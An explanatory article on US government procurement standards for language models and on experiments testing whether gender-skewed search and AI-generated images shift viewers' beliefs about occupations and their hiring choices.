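The Office of Management and Budget issued the implementing guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on December 11, 2025. Agencies must include the two principles in their contracts for language models and request documents such as model or system cards from vendors. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies, so new contracts should now include these terms. An agency would not learn from OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 what kinds of people the products depict by default.

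Supporters of the order argue that taxpayers shouldn't pay for tools that misstate facts to serve a social goal, and that the government, like any customer, may set standards for what it buys. They add that companies can still sell other versions elsewhere, and that the order lets vendors comply partly by disclosing how their systems work.

Critics answer that "ideological" has no clear definition and that an order singling out one set of views is not neutral. They worry that companies will drop work on bias from all their products to protect their federal contracts, and that the government is using its purchasing power to influence speech.

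The historical cases are the easiest part of this dispute, since Google itself called Gemini's pictures a mistake. Prompts that don't specify a worker's gender are harder, because neither principle determines what gender a CEO should have. The neutrality principle covers only intentional choices, so a model that draws almost every programmer as a man because of its training data may comply. A system that rewrites prompts to correct this skew could violate the principle if officials regard the correction as ideological. Developers could reduce that risk by showing users the rewritten prompt, as ChatGPT did with DALL-E 3 when it let them click on a picture to read the caption used to generate it.

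## Experiments on people who see the images

An audit can show that a model draws almost every programmer as a man, but not whether the pictures change what viewers believe. To test that, researchers have to show different pictures to different people and compare their answers. Kay and colleagues did this with image search results in 2015 and found a small effect on estimates of who does a job. Later experiments have also covered hiring choices and generated images.

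### Who does a job and who is suited to it

Someone who sees 97 pictures of male programmers could conclude that nearly all programmers are men, or that men make better programmers. Labor statistics can correct a belief about who does the job but not one about who is suited to it, because the share of women in a job also depends on things like schooling and discrimination.

If images change only viewers' estimates of who works in an occupation, images that match the workforce should mislead them least. If images also change judgments of who is suited to the work, even accurate ones could do harm. For example, a set of images that accurately shows 22% of programmers as women could still lead a recruiter to choose a man over an equally qualified woman.

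### Search results and hiring choices

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) tested both kinds of belief. They showed 130 Americans mock Google image results for four jobs that few people know: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary. For each job, a participant saw either 90% men or equal numbers of men and women. Participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job, before and after seeing the pictures. They then said who was more likely to be hired, and chose between photographs of a male and a female applicant.

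The table shows how often participants answered "woman" or chose the woman, in percent. The paper reports the 31% and 58% figures directly, and its test statistics imply the others.

| Question | Pictures with 90% men | Pictures with 50% men |
|---|---|---|
| Who is more likely to do the job? (before) | 36 | 39 |
| Who is more likely to do the job? (after) | 31 | 58 |
| Who is more likely to be hired? | 27 | 56 |
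| Which applicant do you choose? | 39 | 64 |

Participants were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman after seeing the balanced pictures than after seeing the male-dominated ones. The male-dominated pictures hardly changed their beliefs about who does the job, and the drop from 36% to 31% could be due to chance. Most of the difference came from the balanced pictures, which weakened an existing assumption that the workers were men. Nobody chose an applicant before seeing pictures, so the experiment can't show whether the male-dominated set made hiring choices worse.

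In a second experiment with 137 people, Vlasceanu and Amodio replaced the balanced set with one showing 70% women. This time both sets shifted answers, the male-dominated set by about 11 points toward men and the mostly female set by about 32 points toward women. A third experiment, with 128 people, also asked participants to choose an applicant, and they were 33 points more likely to choose the woman after seeing mostly women.

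These effects look much larger than the three and a half points that Kay and colleagues found. One reason is that people already know something about familiar jobs, whereas the participants knew almost nothing about perukers except what the pictures showed. The form of the question also matters. If someone's estimate of the share of perukers who are women rises from 48% to 52%, their view has barely changed, but their answer changes from "man" to "woman".

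The applicants' photographs came with no qualifications, so participants had little except appearance to go on. They had also just said who was likely to do the job and who was likely to be hired, and may have wanted to be consistent with those answers. In a statistical analysis, the changed belief about who does the job accounted for about two thirds of the effect on hiring. But the researchers randomized only the pictures, so they can't rule out that something else influenced both the belief and the hiring choice.

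### Searching for pictures or text

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 423 Americans to search Google Images for pictures of jobs, search Google News for descriptions of jobs, or look up unrelated things such as apples. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with a job, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Each participant rated 22 jobs from a list of 54 familiar ones.

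Ratings were on average 0.06 further from the neutral midpoint in the image group than in the text and control groups, which did not differ from each other. If participants treated the scale as a measure of gender shares, 0.06 would be 3 percentage points, close to the effect in the 2015 experiment. The effect was much larger for some jobs, such as "model", whose average rating was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

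This outcome measures how strongly people associate a job with a gender. They can associate a job with women without having a percentage in mind or thinking that women do it better. A stronger association can also be more accurate. If someone's rating for nurses moved from the equivalent of 75% women to 80%, the study would record a stronger gender bias, even though the rating had moved closer to the real share of 87%.

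Participants also took an *implicit association test*, which measures how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. In this version, people who associate men with science should sort faster when words for men and words for science share a key. The image group showed a stronger association than the control group (0.11 higher on the test's score, p = 0.005), but its difference from the text group could be due to chance (0.05, p = 0.09). The image group still differed from the control group three days later. Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results suggestive, partly because psychologists disagree about how reliable such tests are.

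In a follow-up study on age, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), 459 Americans searched for pictures of jobs or, in the control group, of unrelated things, then estimated the average age of people in each job. Estimates were 5.46 years lower on average among those who uploaded a picture of a woman than among those who uploaded a picture of a man. That gap is hard to reconcile with the control group results. Compared with that group, estimates were 1.75 years lower after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after a picture of a man, a difference of only about 2.4 years. Participants also chose their own pictures, so some may have picked a young woman because they already associated the job with young women.

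According to the abstract, searching for images also amplifies bias in hiring preferences. But the main evidence is a correlation between the gender people associated with a job and the ideal age they gave for hiring someone to do it. Only the control group, which had not searched for pictures of the jobs, gave ideal ages.

### Generated pictures of financial managers

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Fifty people saw these pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, over 100 rounds. Another 50 saw abstract fractal patterns instead. Before and after the viewing, each participant chose 100 times which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were always a man and a woman from each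 of three groups (white, Asian and Black).

The share of answers naming the white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2% among those who saw the managers and fell from 28.4% to 27.3% among those who saw fractals. The difference between these changes is 7 percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 13 points. More than half of the increase among those who saw the managers came from a fall in the share naming Asian women, from 20.2% to 17.1%. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave similar results.

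The question concerns who does the job, not who would be good at it. Participants had to name one person each time, so their answers aren't estimates of the workforce. Still, the answers seem to have moved away from the facts, at least for the United States. Men were 44.3% of American financial managers in the figures that Glickman and Sharot cite, but the share of participants' choices that were men rose from 54% to 58%.

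The control group saw no financial managers, so the experiment shows the effect of this skewed set compared with no relevant pictures. It doesn't show whether a set that matched the workforce would have made people's answers more accurate. Participants may also have guessed the purpose of the study, since they answered the same question before and after seeing pictures labeled as AI-generated financial managers.

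### Pictures that go against the stereotype

The largest of these experiments with generated images found little effect. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which 1,881 Americans tried what they believed was a new image generator. Participants chose prompts from a menu and saw four Stable Diffusion XL pictures for each. The researchers controlled the gender of the workers in 12 jobs, six stereotypically male (such as physicist) and six stereotypically female (such as nurse).

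Participants then took an implicit association test that measured how strongly they linked brilliance with men rather than women. The table shows the average scores, where a higher score means a stronger link.

| Pictures shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |
| All four workers fit the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
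| At least three fit the stereotype | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two men and two women | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four go against the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical pictures did not strengthen the link, and balanced pictures had no detectable effect either. The two stereotypical conditions were more alike than they sound, because the fourth picture in the second one was a random output from a model that mostly followed the stereotype.

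In the first study, pictures that went against the stereotype weakened the link by 0.29 standard deviations compared with pictures of objects. In the second study the reduction was 0.13, which could be due to chance, though the difference between people who saw these pictures and people who saw none was just significant (p = 0.049). The third study found no such effect, only a small difference in the opposite direction. Sim and colleagues suggest that political news in early 2025 may have made people less receptive, but they did not test this.

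Averaged over the three studies, the effect compared with pictures of objects is about 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.24. There may be a small effect, but these studies were too small to establish one. An experiment would need about 1,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11, and these studies had about 170 per group.

The pictures did not change participants' stated beliefs about gender and brilliance in the first two studies. The researchers did not ask participants to estimate who does each job or say whom they would hire, so the results don't contradict the experiments in which pictures changed those estimates or choices. Someone can learn from a picture that some physicists are women and still associate genius with men.

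### What viewers prefer and choose

In the third study, Sim and colleagues also asked participants what image generators should show. Accurate shares were the most popular choice (44%), followed by equal shares (32%). Another 18% said it didn't matter, and 1% wanted exaggerated differences. Women who had seen balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures were more likely to prefer equal shares, while men's preferences hardly changed.

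Only 4% chose the option that the paper calls counter-stereotypical, which was worded "more women than men in different professions". For nurses, that option would follow the stereotype, so we can infer little from the result about how people would feel about pictures of male nurses.

*Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five experiments with 2,994 American adults. Participants made fewer biased choices when fewer of the generated images available to them were stereotypical, though some decrease would occur even if people chose at random. Awareness of stereotyping was not enough to stop participants from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless.

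### Whether accurate pictures could do harm

None of these experiments compared accurate, exaggerated and balanced sets. Sim and colleagues came closest, but they had no set that matched the workforce. For software developers, a full comparison would need sets with about 2% women (Stable Diffusion XL's share), 20% (the American workforce) and 50%, and a control group that saw no images of developers. Participants would estimate the share of women among developers and choose between similarly qualified applicants. Accuracy would have a drawback if the accurate set improved the estimates but led people to choose fewer women than the balanced set did.

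Vlasceanu and Amodio's first experiment gives some reason to expect that harm. Participants didn't know who really works as a peruker, so for all they knew, the pictures with 90% men were accurate. They still chose fewer women than after seeing balanced pictures. Accurate pictures of a real job in which 90% of workers are men might have the same effect, at least on viewers who know as little about the job and the applicants. Seeing the applicants' qualifications could reduce or remove the effect, and viewers who already know the job may learn less from the pictures.

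There is also some evidence that accurate information improves people's estimates. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, then saw an algorithm's answer. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the percentage pushed their own estimates up by about 2 points. Both effects appeared in answers that participants gave before seeing the algorithm's response, so they had not simply copied it. The experiment covers only half of the question, because it tested estimates of a percentage and not judgments about who is suited to a job.

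A biased writing assistant can affect the jobs people recommend for others. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), participants wrote essays recommending a job for a person described in a biography. When they used an assistant that the researchers had made biased, 71% of the essays recommended a job that fit the person's gender stereotype, compared with 45% in a control group and 39% with a neutral assistant. The essays may partly reflect the assistant's suggestions rather than a change in the participants' own views. Reading an argument for a job also differs from glancing at a picture of someone doing it.

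### Short sessions and artificial tasks

Participants in the financial manager experiment saw the generated pictures for a total of two and a half minutes, then answered immediately. Repeated exposure in ordinary life could have a larger effect, or people could stop paying attention. The difference measured three days later in the image search experiment is a hint that some effects last, but it comes from an implicit test, not from hiring decisions or career choices.

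The tasks also leave out much of the information people normally have, such as the applicants' experience that recruiters usually see. Outside the experiments, someone scrolling past a picture of a manager usually has no reason to think about the gender mix of the profession. Frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views in Sim and colleagues' first two studies, but age, interests or other online habits, rather than the images, could explain the link.

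Most participants were American. Results could differ elsewhere, partly because people see different pictures. When Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google Images for "person" in local languages across 52 countries, the results showed a larger share of men in countries with greater gender inequality. People in those countries may also already hold stronger beliefs about who does which job, so stereotyped pictures might strengthen those beliefs less, and balanced pictures might change them more.

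The experiments also focus on jobs, so they don't show whether pictures of Iranians in turbans change what viewers believe about Iranians, or whether pictures of men watching television affect ideas about who does the housework.
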